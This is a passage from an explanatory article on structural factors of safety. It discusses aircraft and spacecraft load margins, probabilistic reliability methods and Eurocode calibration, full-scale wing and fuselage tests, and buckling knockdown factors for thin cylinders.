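| Unknown failure modes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Errors in design | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered | Excluded |

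Both accounts from the period contradict the NASA list on inaccurate analysis. They make it hard to claim that 1.5 was never meant to cover bad analysis. They don't prove what the factor was originally for, though, because people offered them to explain a number that was already in use or already had support. The NASA list makes more sense as a rule for engineers now, who have better methods.

### What the factor is for and what it absorbs

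The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Extra metal can carry extra load whatever the reason for it, and neither side denies that it can make up for a weak alloy or a bad calculation. Zipay and colleagues accept that the reserve may happen to prevent a failure caused by a manufacturing mistake, but they call this "merely a serendipitous occurrence" and object to planning on it.

Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard safety factor rules as methods for making decisions from incomplete data, not as definitions of which decisions are right. On this view, a designer uses the 1.5 rule to decide when to stop adding metal. Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee that a part is safe, and a part that falls short of it may never break.

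But there is also a real disagreement, which shows up when knowledge improves. If stress analysis became perfect, engineers could reduce a factor that includes an allowance for inaccurate analysis. Better analysis would be no reason to change a factor that covers only the NASA list, because pilots would still fly into the same storms.

The short list also depends on safeguards that other industries may not have. *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) estimates that a factor of 1.5 on its own corresponds to a probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but airliners suffer structural failure on only about one flight segment in 100 million. The paper also examines how certification tests and conservative figures for materials contribute to safety. *Aircraft Structural Safety*, also by Acar, counts errors in modeling and analysis among the uncertainties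 that factors, tests and redundancy protect against, without assigning them all to the 1.5. An engineer who copied the 1.5 into an industry with rough material data and little testing would need it to cover much more than NASA's three items.

### Airliners beyond the limit load

Zipay and colleagues support their account with cases in which airliners went past their limit loads. Storms and turbulence account for most of the losses:

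- A Northwest Orient Boeing 720 broke up in severe turbulence near a thunderstorm in 1963 and crashed in the Everglades.
- A BOAC Boeing 707 met a gust load over Gotemba, Japan, in March 1966 that was considerably above its design limit.
- A Braniff BAC One-Eleven flew into a squall line over Nebraska in August 1966 and broke apart, killing all 42 people on board.
- A Braniff Lockheed Electra broke up in a thunderstorm over Texas in 1968.
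- A tornado destroyed an NLM CityHopper Fokker F28 near Rotterdam in 1981, killing 17.

They also list an Austral One-Eleven whose crew lost control in a thunderstorm in 1981 and a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that disintegrated over Thailand in 1991, killing 223 people. One of the 767's thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forward to slow the airplane after landing, had deployed in flight. The Lauda crash began with a system failure, so it is an odd case for judging a strength factor.

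Three other airliners survived. In November 1963 an Eastern Air Lines DC-8 met turbulence and hail while climbing through 19,000 feet and went into a dive. It lost an engine and one wing was damaged, but the crew used reverse thrust to recover at 5,000 feet and landed at an Air Force base in Louisiana. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over twice and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeding its Mach limit and losing a slat from its right wing. All 89 people on board lived. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes after an engine failed, and the people on board felt up to 5G.

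The 747 case is the most informative because we have a figure for the acceleration. If that airplane was designed to the usual limit of 2.5G for heavy transports, its ultimate load factor was 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75G. It survived 5G, which is a third higher. The factor of 1.5 can't explain this by itself, so something else must have helped. One likely reason is weight, since an airplane that has burned much of its fuel puts less load on its wings at 5G than a fully loaded one would. Metal stronger than its official value could also have helped.

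We cannot calculate a survival rate from these seven losses and three escapes, because the list is partial and airplanes that went slightly past their limits and landed undamaged are less likely to be on it. Zipay and colleagues also do not give the actual load for most of these flights, so the list does not show how many of the lost airplanes a factor of 1.6 or 2.0 would have saved. The cases do show that airliners sometimes exceed the limit load, even though designers set it at the largest load they expect in service.

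Spacecraft have exceeded their limits too. One of Apollo 15's parachutes failed, and the capsule landed at 10 meters per second instead of 8.5, with about 38% more energy. On the first Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from igniting the solid rocket boosters had a higher frequency than engineers expected. It matched one of the Orbiter's natural bending frequencies, and inspectors later found a buckled strut.

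The Shuttle case, in which the crew came home safely, also makes the NASA list harder to apply. Zipay and colleagues class it as a load above the limit, which the factor covers. But the load exceeded the limit because engineers had predicted the wrong frequency, and Zipay and colleagues also write that the factor can't save a design based on an inadequate understanding of the loads.

### Counting the same reserve twice

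The choice of list matters most when several people work on one structure. Take a strut with a limit load of 100 kN and a required factor of 1.5. The designer gives it a strength of exactly 150 kN. Three things then go wrong:

- The actual load in service is 15% higher than the limit load.
- The computer model is wrong about how the structure shares out its loads, so the strut carries 20% more than the model predicted.
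- The strut comes out of the factory 10% weaker than planned.

The engineers responsible for loads, analysis and manufacturing each learn of a problem in their own area, and each decides that the factor of 1.5 will cover it.

| What goes wrong | Strength (kN) | Load on the strut (kN) | Achieved factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 100 | 1.50 |
| High load | 150 | 115 | 1.30 |
| Model error | 150 | 120 | 1.25 |
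| Weak strut | 135 | 100 | 1.35 |
| High load and weak strut | 135 | 115 | 1.17 |
| Model error and weak strut | 135 | 120 | 1.13 |
| High load and model error | 150 | 138 | 1.09 |
| All three | 135 | 138 | 0.98 |

All three engineers are right about their own problem, and the strut would survive any two of the problems together. With all three it breaks:

1.5 × 0.9 ÷ (1.15 × 1.2) = 0.98

The errors multiply, so covering all three takes a factor of 1.15 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.53, which is more than the 1.5 provided. Adding the percentages would have hidden the shortfall, because 15 + 20 + 10 = 45%, which is less than the 50% margin.

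The NASA list prevents this by allowing only one of the three problems, the high load, to use up part of the factor. The analysts have to correct their model, and the factory has to fix the strut or show that its weakness is harmless. If they do, the strut keeps a factor of 1.30 under the high load. On Hansson's list, all three problems are legitimate uses of the factor, so somebody has to keep track of how much each one uses. Hansson's list is more realistic about what goes wrong in practice, but a team that treats it as permission to use the factor will soon use too much of it.

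The designer can also give the model error its own allowance, as ECSS does with its model factor. If the designer multiplies the calculated load by 1.2 before applying the 1.5, the strut needs a strength of 180 kN. With all three errors, it would still have a factor of 180 × 0.9 ÷ 138 = 1.17. But the strut has to be 20% stronger than before, which makes it heavier even if the model turns out to be right.

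Zipay and colleagues want engineers to stop using arbitrary "uncertainty factors" as a general practice, because weight added at the start of a project is almost impossible to remove later. The Apollo program budgeted $10,000 for each pound its engineers removed, and the Shuttle program $50,000. Their objection is fair when it applies to made-up factors, but it is less convincing when engineers have compared a model with measurements and know that it can be off by 20%.

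It also matters how often the three errors would occur together. If each had a 1 in 20 chance and they were independent, all three would affect about one strut in 8,000. But they may not be independent. A project short of time or money can easily end up with poor load estimates, an unchecked model and careless inspection, all on the same strut.

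## Deriving the number from probabilities

An engineer who knows how much a load and a strength vary can calculate how often the load will exceed the strength. The engineer can also start with an acceptable chance of failure and calculate the factor of safety that achieves it. Building codes in the United States and Europe now get their factors partly this way.

### The reliability index

The method treats the load S and the strength R as random quantities, each with a mean and a standard deviation, σ. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, works with the reserve, R − S. The structure fails when the reserve drops below zero, so the failure probability is P(R − S < 0).

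The calculation is easiest when the load and the strength are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The reserve then follows a bell curve too. Its mean is the mean strength minus the mean load, and its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the reliability index:

β = (mean R − mean S) ÷ √(σR² + σS²)

β is the number of standard deviations between the average reserve and failure. A standard table converts it into a probability. A β of 2 means a failure probability of about 1 in 44, a β of 3 about 1 in 740, and a β of 4 about 1 in 32,000.

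Suppose a rod has a mean strength of 200 kN and a mean load of 100 kN, so its factor of safety is 2. If the standard deviations of strength and load are each 10% of the mean, then σR is 20 and σS is 10. The standard deviation of the reserve is √(400 + 100) = 22.4, so β is 100 ÷ 22.4 = 4.47. The table below compares this rod with two others that have the same mean load. "Scatter" is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

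| Mean strength (kN) | Factor of safety | Scatter of strength | Scatter of load | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 10% | 10% | 4.47 | About 4 in a million |
| 200 | 2.0 | 10% | 30% | 2.77 | About 3 in a thousand |
| 150 | 1.5 | 5% | 5% | 5.55 | About 1 in 70 million |

Two of the rods have a factor of 2, but the one with the erratic load is about 700 times as likely to fail as the other. The rod with a factor of only 1.5 is the safest of the three because its load and strength hardly vary. The risk therefore depends on this variation as well as on the factor. Stromeyer had made the same point about steel with his three lots of test results, and β extends it to the load.

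A failure probability also needs a period of time, such as one year or 50 years, and S is the largest load in that period. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, considers practically any statement about a structure's reliability meaningless without a period.

### From Mayer to Cornell

In 1926 Max Mayer, a German civil engineer, published a book on the safety of structures. In its subtitle, he proposed calculating structures from limit forces instead of allowable stresses. Using an allowable stress applies the whole safety margin to the strength. Calculating from the limit force, the force that would make the structure fail, lets an engineer consider the load and the strength separately.

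Aircraft engineers knew that loads on airplanes were unusually variable, but they had generally treated this separately from the choice of strength factors. In 1944 Pugsley tried to combine the two through accident rates, and also allowed for differences in strength among airplanes of the same design. He called the attempt preliminary and elementary.

Columbia University's *Father of Structural Reliability* is named for Alfred Freudenthal, who worked on the problem from the 1940s and joined the university's civil engineering department in 1949. His *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) treats the factor of safety as a random quantity. Each rod has a slightly different strength and meets a different largest load, so the ratio of strength to load varies from rod to rod, and a single figure such as 4 is only the middle of the spread. Freudenthal concluded that the probability of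 failure was the only rational measure of safety.

To calculate that probability exactly, an engineer needs the full distribution of every load and strength, and few have the data. *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969) proposed a format that used only means and standard deviations. The format also covered what Cornell called "professional" uncertainty, from sources such as workmanship, simplified analysis and assumptions about loads. An engineer would give each of these a scatter, as if it were a property of the material. Cornell kept the format looking like the codes designers already used.

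Early versions of the index were mathematically flawed because rearranging an equation could change β. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), a National Bureau of Standards study by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Cornell, demonstrated this with a steel beam. An engineer can check the beam by comparing its bending strength with the bending load, or by comparing the steel's yield stress with the stress in the beam. The two checks are the same equation rearranged, but the early method gave a β of 3.97 for the first and 4.28 for the second. The first value implies a failure probability about four times as high.

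A. M. Hasofer and N. C. Lind published a solution in 1974. The engineer measures each variable in standard deviations from its mean, then finds the combination closest to the means at which the structure just fails. The distance from the means to that combination is β, which stays the same however the engineer arranges the equation. With a more realistic curve for the yield stress, β for the steel beam is 5.14. Engineers call the combination the design point, and it is the most likely way for the structure to fail. For the rod in the first row of the table, the design point is a strength and a load of 120 kN each.

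### A factor for each uncertainty

The design point shows how much of the reserve each variable needs. The 1980 study gives an example in which a single factor of safety greatly overstates the reserve. A tower's own weight squeezes the material on its windward side with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the wind pulls on it with 500 psi, leaving a net pull of 100 psi. If the material can withstand a pull of 200 psi, the factor of safety appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by 20%, the net pull becomes 600 − 400 = 200 psi and the material breaks. The study reports that engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

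Partial factors deal with this by treating each load separately. The study recommended multiplying the wind load by 1.3 and a dead load that counteracts it by 0.9. The pull on the tower becomes (1.3 × 500) − (0.9 × 400) = 290 psi, which is more than 200, so the design fails.

For ordinary floors, the study's rule was:

resistance factor × strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

The resistance factor is below 1 and allows for variation in strength. For a steel rod that might yield, it is 0.90. Suppose the rod carries 50 kN. If 40 kN is dead load and 10 kN is live load, it needs a strength of 64 ÷ 0.90 = 71 kN, an overall factor of 1.42. If 10 kN is dead load and 40 kN is live load, it needs 76 ÷ 0.90 = 84 kN, an overall factor of 1.69. When the live load is three times the dead load, the rule gives 1.67, the AISC figure for yielding.

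This resembles Schumann's 1873 rule for dead and live loads. The difference is that a target β can now determine the factors. Vrouwenvelder describes a simple method:

1. Choose a target β and find the design point for it.
2. Divide the characteristic strength by the strength at the design point. The characteristic strength is a deliberately low value, usually one that 95% of specimens exceed.
3. Divide the load at the design point by the characteristic load, which in this simple version is the mean.

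The next table applies this method to the three combinations of scatter from the earlier rods, with a β of 3.8 in every case.

| Scatter of strength | Scatter of load | Mean strength ÷ mean load | Partial factor on strength | Partial factor on load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 30% | 2.48 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.12 |

All three designs have the same calculated risk, although their overall factors run from 1.31 to 2.48. When the load is erratic, most of the reserve goes on the load. (The two partial factors multiply to less than the overall factor because the characteristic strength is already below the mean.)

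A designer can't work out new factors for every beam, so code writers choose a few that suit most structures reasonably well. Under the Eurocodes, the common European building standards, designers multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, and divide each material's strength by its own factor. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists material factors of 1.0 for structural steel, 1.15 for reinforcing bars, 1.3 for timber and 1.5 for concrete in compression.

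### Calibrating a code

Somebody still has to choose the target β. In theory the choice could come from economics. Vrouwenvelder gives the basic formula, in which the total cost is the cost of building plus the failure probability times the cost of a failure. Engineers would add strength until the next bit of it cost more than it saved. In practice, code writers have mostly taken the target from structures that already exist. This is calibration, and the 1980 American study did it roughly as follows:

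1. The engineers selected common members, such as beams, columns and walls, and designed them to the codes in force in 1979.
2. They collected data on strengths and loads. For compact steel beams, tests gave 1.02 times the strength that theory predicted, and the steel's yield stress was on average 1.05 times its nominal value. Together these made the real beam about 7% stronger than its nominal strength, with a scatter of 13%.
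3. They calculated β for each member, with different proportions of dead load to live, snow, wind or earthquake load.
4. They picked target values of β from the results.
5. They searched for a single set of load factors that came closest to the target across all these situations. For each situation they compared the strength that would meet the target exactly with the strength that the simple rule would require. They squared the difference, weighted it by the importance of the situation, and made the total as small as possible.
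6. They left the resistance factors to the committees for steel, concrete, timber and masonry, and gave them charts showing which factor would produce which β.

Step 3 showed how uneven the old codes were:

| Member designed to the 1979 codes | Loads | Typical β |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | Dead and live | 2.5 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | Dead and live | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead and live | 2.0 |
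| Brick wall, inspected during construction | Dead and live | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, not inspected | Dead and live | 4.7 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Dead, live and earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Dead, live and earthquake | 1.5 |

The engineers set target β values of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. Taken literally, a β of 1.75 means that a member has about a 1 in 25 chance of reaching its limit in 50 years. The engineers suspected that the real risk was lower, partly because the calculation ignored the wind load carried by walls and cladding. They kept the lower targets because buildings did not seem to be having problems. They also listed other possible responses, including raising the wind and earthquake factors, and left that debate to the profession.

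The main objection to calibration is that it is meant to replace judgment with calculation, but its target is set by the judgment behind the old factors. According to the study, the new rules should produce designs "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as existing practice. If the old factors were too high on average, the new ones will be too. Calibration can still move strength from members that have more than they need to members that have too little.

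Engineers must also choose how to average the reliability of old designs. Thoft-Christensen recommends averaging their failure probabilities instead of their values of β, as long as the least reliable members have performed well. Suppose half of all members have a β of 2.5 and half have 3.5. The average β is 3.0, but the average failure probability corresponds to a β of about 2.7, because the less reliable members account for most of that probability. A code that targets the lower β allows cheaper structures.

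German foundation engineers ended up using hardly any probability to set their safety factors. *Reliability Theory and Safety in German Geotechnical Design* (Schuppener and Heibaum, 2011) explains how they obtained the partial factor for the bearing strength of soil. The old overall factor was 2.00. Structural engineers had already fixed the load factors, which averaged about 1.40 for foundations. Dividing 2.00 by 1.40 gives 1.43, which the committee rounded to 1.40. Schuppener and Heibaum conclude that the new system is really still the old overall factor.

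There were sensible reasons for this. The German standards institute had decided in 1998 that any extra cost from a new standard had to be justified. A stricter code could also have forced owners to strengthen sound foundations whenever they altered a building. And the old factors had covered small human errors for decades, though no one had calculated how much of the reserve those errors used up. Copying the factor from the old code kept that allowance, which a calculation based only on measured scatter would have left out.

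Other committees have set targets more directly. The Nordic building authorities based theirs on the consequences of failure and how much warning a structure gives. Their targets range from a yearly failure probability of 1 in 1,000, for a ductile member with reserve strength and no serious consequences, to 1 in 10 million for a brittle failure with very serious ones. The Eurocode's standard target is a β of 3.8 over 50 years, which is a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The target β rises to 4.3 where a failure would have severe consequences and falls to 3.3 where they would be minor.

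Vrouwenvelder points out that the Eurocode's targets ignore the cost of making a structure safer, although the economic theory requires them to account for it. The code also doesn't state whether the targets come from economics or from the protection of life. The American and European numbers are hard to compare because each depends on its own assumptions about loads and materials.

### Tails and missing errors

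These calculations depend on the extreme ends, or tails, of the distributions. If the rod with a factor of 1.5 in the table of three rods fails, the load and the strength are most likely both about 115 kN. That strength is 4.6 standard deviations below the mean, and about one rod in 500,000 would be that weak. As with timber, a realistic number of tests can't show which curve is right for rods this rare.

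Many engineers use a lognormal distribution for the strength of metal, partly because it never goes below zero. If both the load and the strength follow lognormal curves with the same means and scatters as before, the results for the two rods with a factor of 2 change like this:

| Scatter of load | Failure probability, normal curves | Failure probability, lognormal curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 4 in a million | About 1 in 2 million |
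| 30% | About 3 in a thousand | About 9 in a thousand |

Switching to a lognormal curve makes one rod about nine times less likely to fail and the other about three times more likely. The lognormal curve gives fewer very weak rods but more very high loads, and the scatter determines which effect matters more.

Even if the curve is right, a small sample can make the calculated failure probability very inaccurate. With ten tests, an estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. If the first rod's strength really has a scatter of 12.5% rather than 10%, its failure probability is about 100 in a million instead of 4. Verderaime (1992), in *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification*, warned NASA engineers that the formula for β has no correction for limited data. He expected its predictions to be too optimistic, and useless when samples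 were small.

Probabilities are especially hard to estimate for soil. Steelmakers can control their product, but foundation engineers must build on whatever soil is there, and they see only a small part of it. At a German conference in 1982, Pottharst showed that partial factors derived from probabilities could give shallow foundations a fairly consistent level of safety, which the old overall factor did not. But he stressed how little evidence there was about very low and very high values. On a panel of leading engineers at the conference, three favored the probabilistic approach, four opposed it and five were undecided. Franke, another critic, later remarked that the colleagues most optimistic about the approach did the least soil investigation.

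Better data on the tails would still not account for mistakes. Thoft-Christensen gives the example of a steel structure with a mean strength of 380 MPa, a mean stress of 230 MPa, and standard deviations of 25 and 43 MPa respectively. Its β is 3.02, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a thousand. If someone uses a lower grade of steel by mistake, the mean strength falls to 280 MPa, β falls to 1.00, and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 6. The weaker steel comes from a different distribution, which the original calculation did not include.

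If the wrong steel were used in just one structure out of a hundred, the overall probability of failure would more than double. Schuppener and Heibaum cite a Swiss engineer, Schneider, who thought the probability of a serious error was generally ten to a hundred times the calculated probability of failure. Vrouwenvelder writes that methods for analyzing human error are still far from being usefully combined with structural reliability, and that engineers rely on quality assurance and on structures that can survive local damage.

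### Probabilities for comparing designs

Supporters of the method reply that a failure probability can be useful without being a prediction. The 1980 study calls its probabilities "notional" when the true distributions are unknown, meaning that engineers should use them at most to compare designs. If engineers apply the same assumptions to two steel beams and one has a much lower β, that beam probably needs more attention, even if both probabilities are wrong. Doorn and Hansson rely on a similar distinction when they argue for keeping safety factors alongside probabilities.

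Vrouwenvelder goes further and interprets the numbers as degrees of belief. Most structures are one of a kind, and once a bridge is built its strength is fixed, although nobody knows it exactly. The probability therefore describes the engineer's knowledge, and it should change when an inspector finds a crack or when tests show that the steel is better than expected. On this view, the calculation is meant to help someone decide what to build, inspect or repair.

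This defense works well when the designs are similar, because errors in the assumptions affect both in much the same way. It works less well for different kinds of structure. In the 1980 study, an inspected brick wall has a β of 7.4 and a steel beam 2.5. Taken literally, these values make the beam about 90 billion times as likely to fail as the wall. At a β of 7.4, the calculated probability of failure is so small that a single bricklayer's mistake would matter far more than all the variation in the model. The study raises similar doubts about comparing wind with ordinary floor loads, since the simplified calculations might leave out more strength in one case than in the other.

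Comparison also requires a design that engineers already trust to be safe. An unfamiliar structure may have the same β as an ordinary building and still fail in a way the calculation omits.

However, calculated failure probabilities can be close to the observed frequency of collapse. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) found that typical calculated probabilities for eight kinds of structure were between 0.88 and 3.21 times the observed frequency.

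### Recalibrating the Eurocodes

Köhler and colleagues examined how well the second generation of the Eurocodes, which was due by 2026, would meet the target of 3.8. They set up 810 design situations that covered nine combinations of material and failure mode, with different shares of permanent load, wind, snow and loads from people and furniture. They gave more weight to common cases, so concrete beams counted for much more than aluminium ones.

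The draft code lets each country choose among three formulas for combining loads. The average β was 3.74 with the first, 3.51 with the second and 3.48 with the third, all below the target. Köhler and colleagues don't treat this as a safety problem, because different countries had been using the same three options for about 20 years and nobody had reported more failures as a result. They also warn that the absolute values of β depend heavily on their assumptions.

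They trust the differences between designs more. Under the formula with the highest average β, values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Those values correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in a thousand and 3 in a million, so the same rules can produce structures whose calculated risks of failure differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Some of the safer structures probably contain more material than they need, which Köhler and colleagues consider an obstacle to sustainable construction.

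One cause is that the code uses the same factor of 1.5 for all variable loads, although snow is much less predictable than the load on a floor. Köhler and colleagues calculated separate factors as an experiment:

| Load | Existing factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| People, furniture and goods | 1.5 | 1.60 |

The new factors cut the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24. They would also change how strong structures have to be. For example, a light roof with a permanent load of 20 kN and a snow load of 80 kN would have to carry 212 kN instead of 147 kN, an increase of 44%. A heavy floor with a permanent load of 80 kN and 20 kN of people and furniture would need 8% less strength.

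Köhler and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a committee would have good reason to hesitate. If light roofs designed with the existing factor have survived the snow, either the factor of 2.35 is too high or those roofs have strength that the model leaves out. The study did include some known reserves by assuming that steel beams are on average 15% stronger in bending than the design formula predicts, and aluminium beams 27% stronger. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, examines how such "hidden safeties" affect the reliability of structures. They matter when design methods change, because if an engineer replaces a cautious formula with an accurate computer model and uses a smaller beam as a result, the real strength goes down even though every partial factor stays the same.

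## Proving the margin by test

Loading a real structure can show whether it has hidden reserves like these or hidden weaknesses. In a proof test, engineers test the structure above its service load, check that it survives, and usually then put it into service. In a destruction test, they add load until it breaks.

Suppose someone hangs 75 kN on the rod that normally holds a 50 kN machine. If the rod holds, its factor of safety was at least 1.5 at that moment, and knowing this requires no theory of how steel breaks. But the test can't show whether the rod would have broken at 76 kN or at 200. The test load also has to stay below 125 kN, where the steel yields. Pulling the rod until it breaks gives its actual strength, 200 kN, and shows where the break starts, but it destroys the rod, so the result is useful only for very similar rods.

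Proof tests are most valuable when every article goes through one. Suppose a factory makes rods from a brittle material, which breaks without yielding first. Their mean strength is 200 kN, their mean load is 100 kN, and both have a scatter of 10%. As calculated earlier, about 4 rods in a million will fail. If the factory first pulls every rod to 150 kN, about 1 in 160 will break. Provided that the test did not weaken the survivors, they can fail only under a load above 150 kN, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The test would also catch a mistake that the calculation leaves out, such as the use of the wrong material. If that had cut the average strength by a quarter, about half the batch would break during the test.

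### Breaking a wing

Airliner manufacturers calculate the strength of a new design before they test it. Boeing's Mark Jenks, who ran development of the 787, told Air & Space Magazine that certification is based on "analysis supported by test". The test therefore checks the calculation as well as the airplane. FlightGlobal reported that when Boeing tested half of a 787 wing span, engineers raised the load in 10% steps to the limit load and on to 130% of it, then steadily until the structure failed beyond 150%.

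Tests on complete airframes have come out on both sides of the required 1.5:

| Airplane | Highest load (times limit load) | Result | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 1.54 | Wings broke | +0.03 |
| Airbus A380 | 1.45 | Wings broke | −0.03 |
| Boeing 787 | 1.50 | Held | 0 or more |
| Airbus A350 | 1.50 | Held | 0 or more |
| Boeing 777X | 1.48 | Fuselage broke | −0.01 |

The 777's wings broke at 154% of the limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* (1995). Aviation Week reported that the test took two and a half hours and bent each wing about 25 feet before both snapped at the forecast point.

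This was still only one airplane. If the strength of 777 wings had a standard deviation of 3%, and engineers knew nothing else about them, the next airplane would have roughly a one-in-four chance of breaking below 1.5. Engineers do know more, because they also test smaller pieces. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes thousands of tests of small material samples, then of parts and assemblies, before a complete airplane goes into a rig.

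Boeing stopped the 787 wing test at 1.5 times the limit load and eased the wings back down. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test* explains that breaking composite wings could release harmful fibers into the air. Fredericks (2014), in *A350 XWB passes ultimate load wing test*, reported that Airbus reached the same load on the A350 in December 2013 and recorded more than ten thousand channels of measurements. Each test showed that the airplane met the rule, but not how much strength it had left.

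The A380's wings fell short of the required load in a February 2006 test. Flight International reported that Airbus had earlier held them at the limit load for about 45 minutes while engineers tried out the spoilers and ailerons. In the February test, both wings cracked between the engines at the same moment, with the tips more than 24 feet above their normal position. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) put the shortfall at about 3%.

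Airbus had aimed for exactly 1.5. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) reports that its head of engineering, Alain Garcia, said calculations had shown "no margin at ultimate load" after a weight-saving program. If a calculation is equally likely to be a little high or a little low, a wing designed this way will fail its test about half the time. Airbus's calculation was off by only 3%, but with no margin in the design, that was enough for the wing to fail.

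Airbus bolted reinforcing strips to some stringers, the stiffeners that run along the inside of the wing. The strips weighed 16 kg and their bolts 14 kg, according to a report reposted in *A380 modification because of the test results*. Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus would add the strips to wings it had already built and later machine the extra metal into the parts themselves. The co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company told Flight International that "the static test of the wing will not be redone". European regulators certified the A380 without a second destructive test, according to the mailing-list post *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*.

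The 777X broke during a load test in September 2019. Cables and weights had bent its wings up more than 28 feet, compared with at most about 9 feet in normal flight, and bent both ends of the fuselage down. This squeezed the underside of the fuselage until the skin buckled and tore just behind the wing. The pressurized cabin burst, and a passenger door fell to the factory floor. An engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told reporters that a failure at 99% of the target load barely counted. Boeing could use the measurements up to that point to correct its computer model, then reinforce the weak area and prove by analysis that the reinforcement was enough.

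That is a sensible way to repair the part that broke, but it gives less assurance about the rest of the airplane, because the test ends when the weakest point breaks. The A380 test showed that every other part of the wing could carry 1.45 times the limit load. Regulators relied on calculations for the last 3%, although those calculations had been wrong by 3% at the point where the wing broke.

### Cylinders that buckle too early

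Calculations of when thin cylinders would buckle were wrong by far more. In the late 1920s aircraft designers began to use thin metal shells to carry loads, and researchers squeezed thin cylinders from end to end to test their strength. Some buckled at a tenth of the predicted load. The results varied widely even when one researcher tested nominally identical cylinders.

For an ordinary metal cylinder, the theoretical buckling stress is:

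buckling stress = 0.605 × E × t ÷ r

E is the stiffness of the metal, t is the thickness of the wall and r is the radius. NASA's design guide SP-8007, *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders*, tells engineers to multiply this stress by a "knockdown factor", γ:

γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(r ÷ t) ÷ 16

NASA published the guide in 1965 and revised it in 1968 and 2020. The curve has no theory behind it. It runs along the bottom of the results from about 200 compression tests, most of which lie above it. A similar curve for bending, with 0.731 in place of 0.901, came from 145 tests. The formulas give these values:

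| Radius ÷ wall thickness | γ, compression | γ, bending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

An aluminium cylinder with a radius of 2 meters and a wall 5 mm thick has an r ÷ t of 400. With a stiffness of 70,000 MPa, it should in theory buckle at 106 MPa. The knockdown factor reduces this to 38 MPa. The alloy 24ST doesn't yield until about 276 MPa, so a stronger alloy of the same stiffness would not help.

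The designer then applies the factor of safety. With a factor of 1.4, the stress at limit load can be no more than 27 MPa, about a quarter of the theoretical buckling stress. The knockdown factor has already corrected the known error in the theory, so the 1.4 remains to cover unexpected loads.

Engineers started using such corrections before researchers had explained why they were needed. *On the Development of Shell Buckling Knockdown Factors* credits Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien, L. H. Donnell and C. C. Wan, and Warner Koiter with tracing the problem to small imperfections. The theory assumed a perfect cylinder, but a slight dent or wave in the wall can make a thin cylinder start to collapse early. Once it starts to buckle, it can carry much less than a perfect one could before buckling. Researchers made many of the early test cylinders before they understood this, so they did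 not control the shape carefully.

The old curve is therefore too cautious for many modern cylinders. In high-precision tests, cylinders commonly reach 70% to 90% of the theoretical load. But a curve drawn below one set of test results can't be trusted for cylinders unlike the ones tested. The 1968 guide's advice on layered materials was based on tests of just three cylinders of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine of glass fiber and epoxy. For cylinders with closely spaced stiffeners, the guide suggested a knockdown factor of 0.75, but most designers preferred 0.65, the lowest result in a separate review of tests.

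NASA later set up the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project to develop better values. Its engineers measure large cylinders and test them to check detailed computer models. *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* describes one of these tests, from December 2017. When the models include the cylinder's real shape, its supports and any uneven loading, their predictions can come within about 5% of the measured buckling load.

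The 2020 guide still recommends the old curve, which came from the lowest results of many rough tests, for early design work. It also lets engineers use a model to calculate a knockdown factor for their particular cylinder. The model must include measured or worst-expected imperfections, and engineers must check it against a few careful tests, aiming for agreement within 10%. Engineers had already used a model checked against a full-scale buckling test for the cases of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. This saved weight and let the Shuttle stand on the launch pad in stronger winds.

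### The Comet's test fuselage

A test can also make engineers too confident. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a pressurized cabin whose skin stretched slightly on every flight. During development, engineers repeatedly pressurized a test fuselage to see how long it would last. Japan's Failure Knowledge Database reports that they found the first fatigue cracks after 18,000 cycles. The intended safe life was 10,000, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

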